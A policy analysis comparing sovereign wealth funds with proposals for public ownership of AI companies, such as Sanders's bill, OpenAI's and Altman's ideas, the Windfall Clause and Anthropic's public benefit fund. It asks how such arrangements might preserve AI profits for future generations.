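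Alberta has almost as many people as Norway and began saving 20 years earlier, but Norway's fund is now roughly a hundred times larger. Alberta's government kept its fund small without raiding it, because it stopped adding money and took out the earnings. Part of the gap has other causes, since Norway taxes oil more heavily and Alberta's oil also helps to pay for the rest of Canada.

### Which protections held

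Rules that require regular deposits have failed when governments ran short of money. Alberta and Kuwait both changed theirs by ordinary law after oil prices fell. Alaska's deposit rule is in its constitution and has survived several slumps. Norway's government can withdraw money in the same year it makes a deposit, so a deficit doesn't force it to choose between saving and paying its bills.

Alaska's constitution has kept the fund's principal safe for fifty years, but it does not cover the dividend formula or the inflation transfers, which rest on ordinary law and have not been followed consistently. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) explains that the trustees want to merge the principal and the earnings reserve into one account and put a limit on withdrawals into the constitution. This would protect the earnings, but it would also let the state draw on what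 is now protected principal after a bad year in the markets. Under the present arrangement, the reserve's uncommitted realized earnings would cover less than three years of withdrawals, so a long slump could leave the state unable to pay for services while tens of billions of dollars stay in the principal, where the state cannot spend them.

Norway's spending guideline has worked even though it isn't written into the constitution. Broad agreement among the political parties helps, and so does the fact that anyone can look up what the fund owns and how much the government takes from it. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and the fund has earned high returns, so a country that copies the guideline may not get the same result.

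### Whether AI income is like oil income

The usual reason for saving oil money does not apply to AI. Each barrel that Norway sells leaves one fewer for later Norwegians, but selling the use of an AI model depletes neither the model nor the writing it learned from. Companies do wear out chips and burn fuel, but they already count most of this as a cost. Hardly any public asset is shrinking, so the Hartwick rule, under which a country invests the profits from exhaustible resources in other assets, gives a government almost no reason to save AI profits.

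Norway's oil also belonged to the state before anyone pumped it. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and owns stakes in many fields. AI profits belong to shareholders, so a government would have to tax them, buy shares or receive shares as a gift, as some bills in the US Congress and offers from AI companies propose. There may not be much profit to tax yet. Anthropic, for example, is still making large losses.

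The case for saving is stronger if AI profits turn out to be temporary. Competition could push prices down until AI companies earn very little, even if AI remains very useful. Customers would gain from lower prices, but the government would lose the revenue. The arithmetic in the oil example applies to any income that lasts 20 years, whether or not earning it depletes a resource.

But nobody knows how long the income would last, because no survey can measure the remaining years of AI profits the way geologists can estimate the oil left in a field. If AI taxes bring in $100 billion a year for only ten years, and savings earn 3 percent, the government can spend about $26 billion a year forever. If the income lasts 20 years, it can spend about $45 billion a year, and if the income never ends, it can spend the full $100 billion.

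Norway's method requires no such forecast. A government could deposit all its AI revenue in a fund and spend 3 percent of the fund each year. If the profits soon disappear, it will have saved most of them. If they continue, people in the early years will have given up money for successors who are probably richer.

The 3 percent spending rate would also need to change with returns. A fund that earns 15 percent and spends 3 percent grows by nearly 12 percent a year. If everyone is growing richer at a similar pace, giving later generations ownership of capital is a better reason to save than meeting their needs. Revenue from wage taxes would shrink as machines replaced workers, and a public fund could give citizens a share of the income from capital. To maintain that share, the fund would need to keep up with total wealth as well as with prices.

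What the fund should own depends on where the AI companies are. Norway invests its fund entirely abroad, partly so that its savings don't rise and fall with its own economy. By the same reasoning, a country that collects large taxes from AI companies should invest its savings outside AI. A country with no such companies might want to own AI shares, as insurance in case AI replaces its workers and the profits go abroad.

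Most countries are in the second position, and few have savings like Norway's. Countries that buy foreign AI shares will depend on the goodwill of the countries where the companies are based, as Norway found with Caterpillar. A fund in the United States would normally serve Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's people. Later generations elsewhere would benefit only if their own governments bought shares or the United States agreed to share the income.

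## Proposals for a public fund that owns shares in AI companies

In 2026 American politicians, companies and writers proposed several ways for the public to own shares in AI companies. Depending on the plan, the government would receive the shares as a gift, take them as a tax or buy them with borrowed money. By early December none of the plans had become law, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a deal to give the government stock.

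### From OpenAI's paper to the Sanders bill

*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to decide where the first money would come from, and described its ideas as "early and exploratory". Gardels quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

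Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested filling such a fund by requiring every company above a certain valuation to hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value each year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and 39 percent after twenty. New companies would start contributing shares once they passed that valuation. This would help a fund meant to last a century, because the most valuable companies a century from now probably don't exist yet.

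A smaller offer became public in July. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI, in the hope that other AI companies would do the same. The deal would probably need an act of Congress. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) reports that Altman's version would not give the public board seats. A week later, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026), Altman complained of "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5 percent would be worth about $62 billion, or roughly $180 for each American.

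Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants ten times as large a share. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies in newly issued stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would leave its previous owners with half the company. The tax would apply to any firm with more than $200 million in yearly sales from advanced AI models, AI data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. Companies that also have other businesses would get 90 days to split off the AI part. Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

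Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would apply again whenever a company issued stock. For every share a company sold to a new investor, it would have to give the Treasury another one for free. That would be a heavy cost for companies that still depend on outside money, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and elect as many directors as they could. The president would appoint the commissioners for five-year terms from lists that congressional leaders provide. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the directors they chose could pursue these goals even when that harmed shareholders. The Treasury would receive half of every class of stock, including the Class T stock that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect most of the company's board, so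 the trust could probably no longer fill those seats alone.

The bill would authorize Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Schena notes that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. But according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again.

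President Donald Trump has expressed interest in a public stake in AI companies but has not published a plan. In 2025 he ordered officials to design a national wealth fund, but they have made little progress. His administration has instead struck about 30 deals for stakes in companies, worth $27 billion in total. In June 2026 he told reporters that a stake in the AI giants could become "a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). When asked in October about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In the same interview he rejected nationalizing the companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Reportedly Wants The Fed To Stop Raising Rates*.

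The political reformer Steven Hill says California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is one of the politicians who have promoted their own version of a fund. Hill sets out a more ambitious plan in The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?*. The federal government would sell ten-year Treasury notes every month, invest the money for a decade and spend the profit on public services.

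| Plan | Source of the shares | Who votes them | Yearly spending | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Undecided | No set amount | Every US citizen |
| Altman's reported offer | A gift of 5% from each company | No board seats for the public | Undecided; Hill expects a sale over ten years | American households |
| Sanders's bill | A 50% tax paid in new shares | A federal commission | 5% of the fund's value, if Congress approves it | People in the United States |
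| Trump's remarks | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | "The American public" |
| Hill's permanent fund | Purchases with borrowed money | Undecided | Profits on investments held for ten years | Americans, mainly through public services |

### What each plan would leave for later Americans

None of these plans names people not yet born as beneficiaries. They would benefit only if living people left something in the fund.

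Sanders's bill would do the most to preserve the fund's capital, because it does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments. If the shares return 7 percent a year after inflation, a fund that pays out 5 percent of its value each year would grow by about 2 percent a year and be seven times as large in 2126. If the shares return only 3 percent, the same payments would shrink the fund by about 87 percent over the century. The bill contains no rule that would reduce payments when returns are low.

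It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Sanders's office promises each American more than $1,000 a year, which would cost about $350 billion annually. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the promised 5 percent is about ten times what technology companies usually pay in dividends. At the usual rate, each person would get about $100 a year. The commission could sell shares to make up the difference, but it would gradually lose its votes. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years and 18 percent in twenty.

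Cameron concludes that the government cannot sustainably use its shares both to regulate companies and to pay for benefits. This is slightly overstated, since AI companies might pay large dividends once they spend less on growth. But for the next decade or so, the commission would have to choose between large payments and lasting control.

Altman's offer, as Hill describes it, would leave later generations even less. Hill estimates that the government would receive about $800 billion in shares if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta matched OpenAI's 5 percent. He understands the plan as a wasting fund, which the Treasury would sell off over ten years. He estimates a gain of $1.4 trillion to $2.5 trillion, depending on how the government invests the money and for how long.

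Suppose the shares rise by 10 percent a year, and the government sells a tenth of the original shares at the end of each year. Its proceeds, in billions of dollars, are:

80 × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1¹⁰) ≈ 1,400

This total includes the original $800 billion, so the gain is about $600 billion. After the tenth sale the government owns nothing.

If the government instead pays out 4 percent of each year's opening balance, the fund grows by a net 6 percent a year. Over ten years it pays out about $420 billion and ends with about $1.43 trillion. If the companies pay no dividends, the fund has to sell some shares to make these payments, but it still owns about 69 percent of its original holding.

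The permanent fund looks much better for later generations, but it is more exposed to a crash. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. The table shows the effect of a 60 percent fall, in billions of dollars, assuming that 10 percent growth then resumes.

| | No crash | 60% fall after year 5 | 60% fall after year 10 |
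|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a tenth of the shares each year: total proceeds | 1,400 | 880 | 1,400 |
| Sell a tenth of the shares each year: amount left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay out 4% a year: total paid out | 420 | 280 | 420 |
| Pay out 4% a year: amount left | 1,430 | 570 | 570 |

If the crash comes after year 10, the permanent fund's payments and remaining assets total less than $1 trillion, compared with $1.4 trillion from the sale, but only the fund has assets left for people born later.

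The government doesn't have to choose between these policies, because it can sell AI shares without spending the money. A fund that had moved half its assets out of AI before the crash would lose 30 percent instead of 60, as long as its other investments held their value. Those investments might also fall, though. Prospect notes that seven technology companies with large AI investments make up about a third of the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American firms. A fund that sold its AI shares and bought the index would still have a lot of money in AI. This concentration is sovereign investors' main worry about AI investments, according to Invesco's *AI in Sovereign Investing*.

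Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people would have come to expect the payments. A 60 percent fall would cut a $1,000 payment to $400, and Congress would then face pressure to make up the difference from taxes or by spending more of the fund.

### When the regulator owns the companies

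A government that owns AI shares would profit when AI companies grow, including when they grow by taking risks with other people's safety. Even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026).

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals but think this conflict would prevent the fund from achieving them. They expect a government with a large stake to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where its use is irresponsible. They suspect AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favorable policies in return. An article in Prospect similarly suggests that Altman may consider 5 percent of his company a low price for protection against regulation.

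The timing of OpenAI's offer shows why people worry about the government owning shares in companies it regulates. In early July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and the company got permission about a week after news of the offer came out. There is no evidence that the offer affected the decision. But if the government had already owned the stock, the public would have had good reason to wonder whether that influenced the decision.

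A defender of the fund can reply that governments already have a financial interest in every profitable company, because they tax it. The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21 percent. If the government also owned 5 percent of a company, its share of the profits would rise to about 25 percent. A 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60 percent. By this measure, Altman's offer would change the government's incentives fairly little, while Sanders's bill would change them greatly.

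But shares create a more immediate conflict than taxes. Companies that lose money pay little tax, but their stock can still be worth trillions, and its price reacts to a new regulation within minutes. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. Every voter would have a small reason to oppose the rule, while many of the people it protected might not be born yet.

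Nathan Sanders and Schneier propose taxing AI companies instead of owning them. They cite Norway, where they think the state's dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. The example supports their worry about public ownership but weakens the case for their tax. Norway makes most of its oil money by taxing and owning production at home, so it would have much the same reason to keep drilling if its fund held no oil shares. A tax on AI use would likewise give the government a reason to want more AI use.

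They also suggest that governments build public AI models that private companies would have to match or beat, which would avoid this problem. They point to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions developed, but concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best private models on performance. A public model could give later generations an alternative to a few companies' products, but only if governments kept paying to update it.

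Bernie Sanders's bill deals with the conflict by letting government directors put the public's interests ahead of profits. But the bill would create a different danger, because the same commission would choose directors at all the leading AI companies. American antitrust law normally forbids one person to serve on the boards of two competitors. The bill would forbid the commission to coordinate rivals' competitive conduct, but in *An End to AI Competition*, the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when all the government's directors have the same goals.

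Some coordination between AI companies might benefit future people. One company has little reason to hold back a dangerous model if its rivals will release theirs, and a shareholder with half the votes in each company could get them all to wait. The ban on coordination might make this illegal. The commission would also serve a government that could use the votes for surveillance or political favors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporate and government power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

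It would be safer for a public fund to hold non-voting shares in companies across many industries, while an independent regulator set the same safety rules for every AI company. The government would still have some interest in high AI profits, but the fund would also lose money if an AI accident damaged the rest of the economy. This arrangement would give up the direct control that Sanders wants, and would work only if the regulator had enough power to block the release of an AI system.

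### Debt and later governments

Most countries with large savings funds had surplus income to put in them. The United States runs a deficit, so a fund that bought AI shares would have to borrow the money.

Hill accepts this and thinks his fund could eventually produce $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year. That would require a very large debt. Suppose the government borrows at 5 percent and earns 10 percent on its investments. After ten years, each borrowed dollar has grown to $2.59 and the government owes $1.63 with interest, leaving a profit of 96 cents. To make $3 trillion a year, the government would have to borrow about $3.1 trillion every year. By the end of the first decade it would owe more than $31 trillion, about twice what all the world's sovereign wealth funds hold.

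If the investments ended the decade at half their expected value, the government would lose 33 cents on each dollar it borrowed. The Nasdaq took 15 years to return to its peak of March 2000, which contradicts Hill's claim that American index funds have always risen over any period of five to ten years. Under his plan, living people would spend the profits of good decades, and later taxpayers would owe the debt left by bad ones.

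Shares that the government receives as a gift or a tax require no new debt, but keeping them has a cost. The Treasury could sell $800 billion of shares and pay off existing debt, which at 5 percent interest would save $40 billion a year. This would also help future people, who would otherwise inherit the debt. Keeping the shares is better for them only if the shares return more than the government's borrowing rate by enough to justify the risk.

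Later governments might also spend the fund or change its purpose. A Hoover Institution commentary compares the AI proposals with the early history of Social Security, the American public pension system. The original 1935 law would have built a large reserve from payroll taxes, and policymakers debated whether to invest it in private companies. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who supported Social Security, feared that this would give Washington too much economic and political power. Congress restricted the reserve to special government bonds, and within four years it had largely given up the plan for a large reserve and moved toward using current workers' taxes to pay current pensions.

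The commentary presents this as a warning that politicians redirect savings to new priorities. That is fair, but the reserve's critics also had good reasons to oppose the government owning much of American industry. A fund of AI shares would face both political pressure to redirect its savings and objections to government ownership.

Canada has done better with its national pension fund, which has grown to more than C$700 billion since parliament created its investment board in 1997. An independent process selects the board's directors, who appoint the managers and set investment policy. The fund's assets are legally separate from the government's, and changing the governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Canadians also have a personal reason to defend the fund because they know it pays for their own pensions, whereas people living in 2126 cannot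 act now to defend a fund held for them.

Sanders's bill has some similar protections. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, and the fund could not bail out failing companies. But a later Congress could amend any part of the law by an ordinary vote, without the consent of any state. A constitutional amendment like Alaska's would protect the fund much more strongly, but it would need the approval of three quarters of the states.

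The Hoover commentary also warns that taking shares would discourage people from building new companies. A gift of 5 percent would hardly matter, since companies routinely give up more than that to raise money, but a 50 percent tax that also applied to later share issues could matter a great deal. The estimate of $7 trillion assumes, very optimistically, that AI companies would keep their current market value after the government took half their stock.

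### A common fund or an account for every child

A government could reduce the risk that later governments will spend the fund by dividing its shares among individuals. Axios mentions "Trump accounts" as one possible way to distribute OpenAI's stock. Congress created these investment accounts for American children in 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028, and the child generally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. Anthropic has suggested investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

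Each account has an owner, so a government that tried to take the money back would face millions of angry families. But the owners would all be people alive today. If the government divided $800 billion equally among the roughly 73 million Americans under 18, each would get about $11,000. A child born in 2040 would get nothing unless a parent chose to pass some on. People who needed cash would also tend to sell first, so the shares might end up with those who were already rich.

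A common fund could pay for an account for each child at birth. Paying out 4 percent, an $800 billion fund could spend $32 billion in its first year, or about $8,900 for each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States. It could do the same for later generations if its returns held up. Each generation would own something the government could not easily take, while the capital remained for the next one. The fund would still need protection from politicians, but expectant parents would have a direct interest in defending it.

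The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes relying on ordinary share ownership. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In this model, one or more companies develop advanced AI under the laws of their host country and sell shares to investors around the world. People and governments everywhere could then share in the profits without waiting for the host country to redistribute them. The model also needs fewer new institutions than an international government project.

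Anthropic's stock market listing moved the industry some way toward this. OpenAI has delayed its own listing, and Altman says the company won't go public until it can give stronger assurances about the safety of its models (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). Altman also thinks waiting too long would be bad for the world.

Buying a share is very different from receiving one as a gift, because the price already reflects what investors expect AI to earn. Buyers gain only if the company beats those expectations or if they are being compensated for taking a risk. Rich people and rich governments can also buy the most, while most poor countries have no comparable savings. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment company MGX, for example, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*.

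Widely held shares would not necessarily spread control either. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic stock, but the founders have a majority of votes on most matters. Future people would own shares only if living people bought them and passed them on. Bostrom's model would allow a government to buy shares for a permanent fund but doesn't require it to.

Bostrom's approach at least lets foreigners take part. Sanders's bill would spend the money only on people in the United States, even though its findings describe AI as the product of humanity's collective intelligence and call for its wealth to benefit humanity. Other governments could respond by taxing AI companies' sales in their own countries and saving the revenue, though a small country has little power to make a foreign company pay.

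The bill could reduce the savings that other countries have set aside for future generations. Norway's fund owns part of Nvidia, and Nvidia would have to give the Treasury as many new shares as it already had outstanding. Norway would own the same number of shares but half as much of the company.

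## Pledges by AI companies and founders to give away extreme profits

A company can promise to share extreme profits before it has earned any. Such a promise needs no new law and can benefit people in every country, whereas national taxes mostly help the country that collects them. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, a contract that commits an AI company to donate part of its profits if they become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) sets out how it could work under American law.

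Companies might sign a contract to give away a share of extreme profits while such profits still seem unlikely, because the promise then costs them little. It can also help them immediately by attracting employees and making governments less inclined to seize the company. Once a company expects the profits, the promise becomes expensive and its managers have less reason to sign.

If a company waits until it has made extreme profits before pledging to share them, it can still choose whether to give. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

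### How much a company would owe

The payments depend on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The profit at which payments begin therefore rises as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest four illustrative brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of it, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of profits above 10 percent.

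As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. The table shows what a company would owe on profits equal to 2 percent of world product, assuming world product is about $120 trillion.

| Part of the profit, as a share of world product | Rate | Owed, as a share of world product | Owed in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Next 0.9% | 1% | 0.009% | $10.8 billion |
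| Last 1% | 20% | 0.2% | $240 billion |
| Total: 2% | | 0.209% | About $251 billion |

The company would give away about 10 percent of its $2.4 trillion profit. If it earned half as much, it would owe less than 1 percent.

No company is close to the 20 percent bracket, which starts at a profit of $1.2 trillion a year. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of world product. Technology companies have become much more profitable since then, so a few might now owe a little at the 1 percent rate.

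Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Even if all of that were profit, it would owe nothing. But L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company's first-half revenue rose from $1.2 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026. If revenue kept growing that fast, it would pass $1.2 trillion a year in little more than a year. Such growth is very unlikely, and profits are harder to earn than revenue. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes that growth had already slowed by the third quarter. Even so, the trigger looks less remote than it did in 2020.

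### Whether directors may sign

Directors of an ordinary company must act in its interests, so shareholders might sue them for pledging to give away trillions of dollars. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts generally defer to directors' business decisions but require gifts to be reasonable. They use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts as a guide, which O'Keefe and colleagues give as 10 percent of a company's taxable income. The clause could require far more than that.

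They answer that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost at the time the company signs. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. With future costs discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise would cost about $650 million. The largest corporate cash donor in 2015 gave $447 million, so this would be an unusually large gift but not an absurd one.

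They compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, soon after investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been ridiculous pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them.

The argument gets weaker as AI companies come closer to such profits. If a company signing today had a 10 percent chance of owing the same $488 billion a year from 2036, the cost calculated the same way would be about $170 billion, which few boards could justify spending on goodwill.

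Anthropic and OpenAI have more room than most companies to give away profits because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

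The contract becomes fairly safe from shareholders if they don't challenge it early, because they normally have only about three years to sue after the company signs. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a shipping contract from 1986, and the court rejected their argument that each new payment was a new wrong. If a company signed a clause in December 2026, shareholders would therefore find it hard to overturn after 2029, perhaps long before any large payment fell due.

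### Making a very rich company pay

The contract would be between the company and a "distributor", the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. If the company refused to pay, the distributor could sue. American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return. The small payments in the 1 percent bracket would also make the contract easier to enforce, because a company that had made them could hardly argue later that it never meant to be bound.

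The contract can block some obvious ways of avoiding payment. It can count the profits of subsidiaries, so that moving money within the group doesn't reduce what the company owes. Selling the AI business to a company that hasn't signed doesn't reduce it much, since the sale price counts as profit. Delaware companies also can't lawfully pay dividends with money they need for their debts.

It would be harder to stop a company from splitting up to reduce what it owes. If a company with profits of 2 percent of world product became four independent companies with 0.5 percent each, they would together owe 0.016 percent instead of 0.209 percent, a saving of more than 90 percent. To prevent this, the clause would have to bind all the resulting companies and apply to their combined profits.

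Accounting profit can also be a poor measure of how rich a company is becoming. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion loss in Anthropic's accounts to its rising share price, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. The company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A clause based on ordinary accounts could excuse a company from its pledge because its share price had risen.

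A company that earned more than 1 percent of world product would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. It could outspend its opponents in court, or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in the lawsuit. These measures would help the distributor in a hard-fought case, but not against a company that could ignore the court.

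The company might not need to break the contract, because it and the distributor can change the terms whenever they both agree. A distributor that wanted money soon might accept a smaller payment now instead of a larger one later, and people not yet born could not object. A partial remedy is to let an outsider sue the distributor's managers if they neglect its purpose, much as the enforcer of a Delaware purpose trust can.

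OpenAI's history shows how easily such terms can change. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any profit beyond that was to go to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, while it was still losing money, and the nonprofit received shares instead.

### A race in which the winner shares the prize

A windfall clause might also make AI development safer, because companies have less reason to rush if the winner must share the profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding a clause to an earlier model of an AI race.

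Each company in the model has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

The companies' "enmity", e, measures how much they mind losing. At e = 0, a rival's victory is as good as their own. At e = 1, it is as bad as a disaster. If all the companies know one another's capabilities, and the winner's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the winner chooses:

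s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, s is 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose every company promises to donate a share τ of the prize. Let d measure how bad the companies consider the donation, on the same scale as e. Sharing narrows the gap between winning and losing, which reduces the enmity to:

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If d = 0.2 and the companies promise to give away about 65 percent of the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The winner can then be completely safe and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.87 despite the donation.

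Companies have more reason to sign a pledge when the race is more dangerous. With two companies, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the average risk of disaster is about 23 percent. Before they know who is ahead, both companies gain from promising the whole prize if d, their dislike of donating it, is no more than about 0.4. With five companies, the risk rises to about 45 percent and the limit on d to about 0.67, so they would sign even if they disliked the donation somewhat more than a rival's victory. Since d depends on who receives the money, a promise to people in 2126 would work best among companies whose leaders care about those people.

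The promises in these examples are much larger than the Windfall Clause's. Under the clause, a company whose profits equal 2 percent of world product would give away only about 10 percent of them. In the example with a 60 percent risk, a promise of that size would reduce the risk only to about 56 percent. The suggested brackets would therefore hardly slow a race, though they might pay for many good things.

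The model also assumes that only one company wins, that a disaster hurts every company equally, and that the clause takes effect only if all competitors sign. In reality, several companies sell advanced AI at the same time. Any of them could refuse to sign, and some are based in rival countries.

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead. But under their formulas, in the example with two companies, the leader has a 56 percent chance of being far enough ahead to be completely safe without a clause, in which case it would do better by keeping the whole prize. With five companies, the chance is about 24 percent. The losing companies would still want the clause, so its success would depend on whether a court could hold the leader to its promise.

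### Giving shares before the profits arrive

The Collective Intelligence Project, which researches public participation in governing technology, objects that the clause takes effect only after wealth has concentrated. Under the suggested brackets, a company would give away almost nothing until its profits passed 1 percent of gross world product. By then, its owners could have bought a great deal of land and political influence. Anthropic, for example, would owe nothing, although its founders are already very rich.

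O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payments on a company's market value, or making them in shares. Either could address part of the objection. But they want any donated shares to be non-voting, and they acknowledge that the clause would spread the profits from AI but not control of it.

Anthropic's public benefit fund and its founders' pledge both use shares, and neither requires a windfall to take effect. The table compares them with the Windfall Clause and with the Windfall Trust, one of the distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues outline.

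| Arrangement | Who controls the money | Whether the promise is binding | Whether it could save for later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The distributor | Yes, if a company signs and a court can enforce it | Yes, if the contract allows it |
| Windfall Trust | Its trustees | Only if a company signs a clause in its favor | Yes, by investing for future beneficiaries |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Each founder, until the gift | Only if the founder has signed a contract or made an irrevocable gift | Yes, if the founder chooses a recipient that saves |
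| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic, as its sole owner | The first 5 percent needs stockholder approval, and the board may decline to add more | Yes, but Anthropic has announced no duty to do so |

Everyone alive would be an equal beneficiary of the Windfall Trust. If it received the $251 billion from the earlier example and paid it all out, each person would get about $30. Its trustees could instead invest the money for people born later, but only living beneficiaries could sue the trustees, and they might well do so to get larger payments now. The trust could also buy the AI company, which would return some of the money to the company's investors but leave later generations a very valuable asset if the trust kept it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the trust would count as charitable, which in many places would affect how long it could last.

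Anthropic's founders have promised much more than the company has. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that they have pledged 80 percent of their equity. That is about 10 percent of the company and would be worth roughly $170 billion at the December 4 price. The founders' pledge, the fund and a program that matches employees' donations would together direct about 20 percent of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

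Fortune (2026) describes the pledge as 80 percent of the founders' wealth, not their equity. The difference could be large if a founder sold shares and made or lost money elsewhere. Individual donors lose their commitment at a rate roughly estimated at 10 percent a year, so a founder who waited ten years would have about a 35 percent chance of still wanting to give. A famous person who promised publicly is probably less likely to change their mind, but a founder could also die or divorce before making the gift.

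Anthropic's board can add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50 percent. How large the fund could become depends partly on how Anthropic will measure those rises, which it had not explained in October, according to Business Today. Suppose the value rises tenfold and the board makes every addition. The fund would end up with 15 percent of the company if each step is 50 percent above the last one, but 41 percent if each step is 50 percent of the original baseline.

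Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company over a tax-exempt charity so that the fund could switch between different kinds of giving, including direct payments to particular groups of people. This form also avoids the 5 percent minimum payout for foundations, so the fund could save for a century if Anthropic wanted. But as sole owner, Anthropic could also spend everything on workers who lose their jobs in the 2030s, or hold the shares with no plan for them.

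Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, recommended giving the shares directly to the public. This would remove them from Anthropic's control but, like investment accounts for today's children, would not guarantee anything to people born later.

Anthropic's founders could do more for people in 2126 by giving shares now to an independent trust that had to save part of them, with an outside enforcer who could sue the trustees. They would give up very little control of the company, because they would keep the special share that gives them most of their votes. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote that share.

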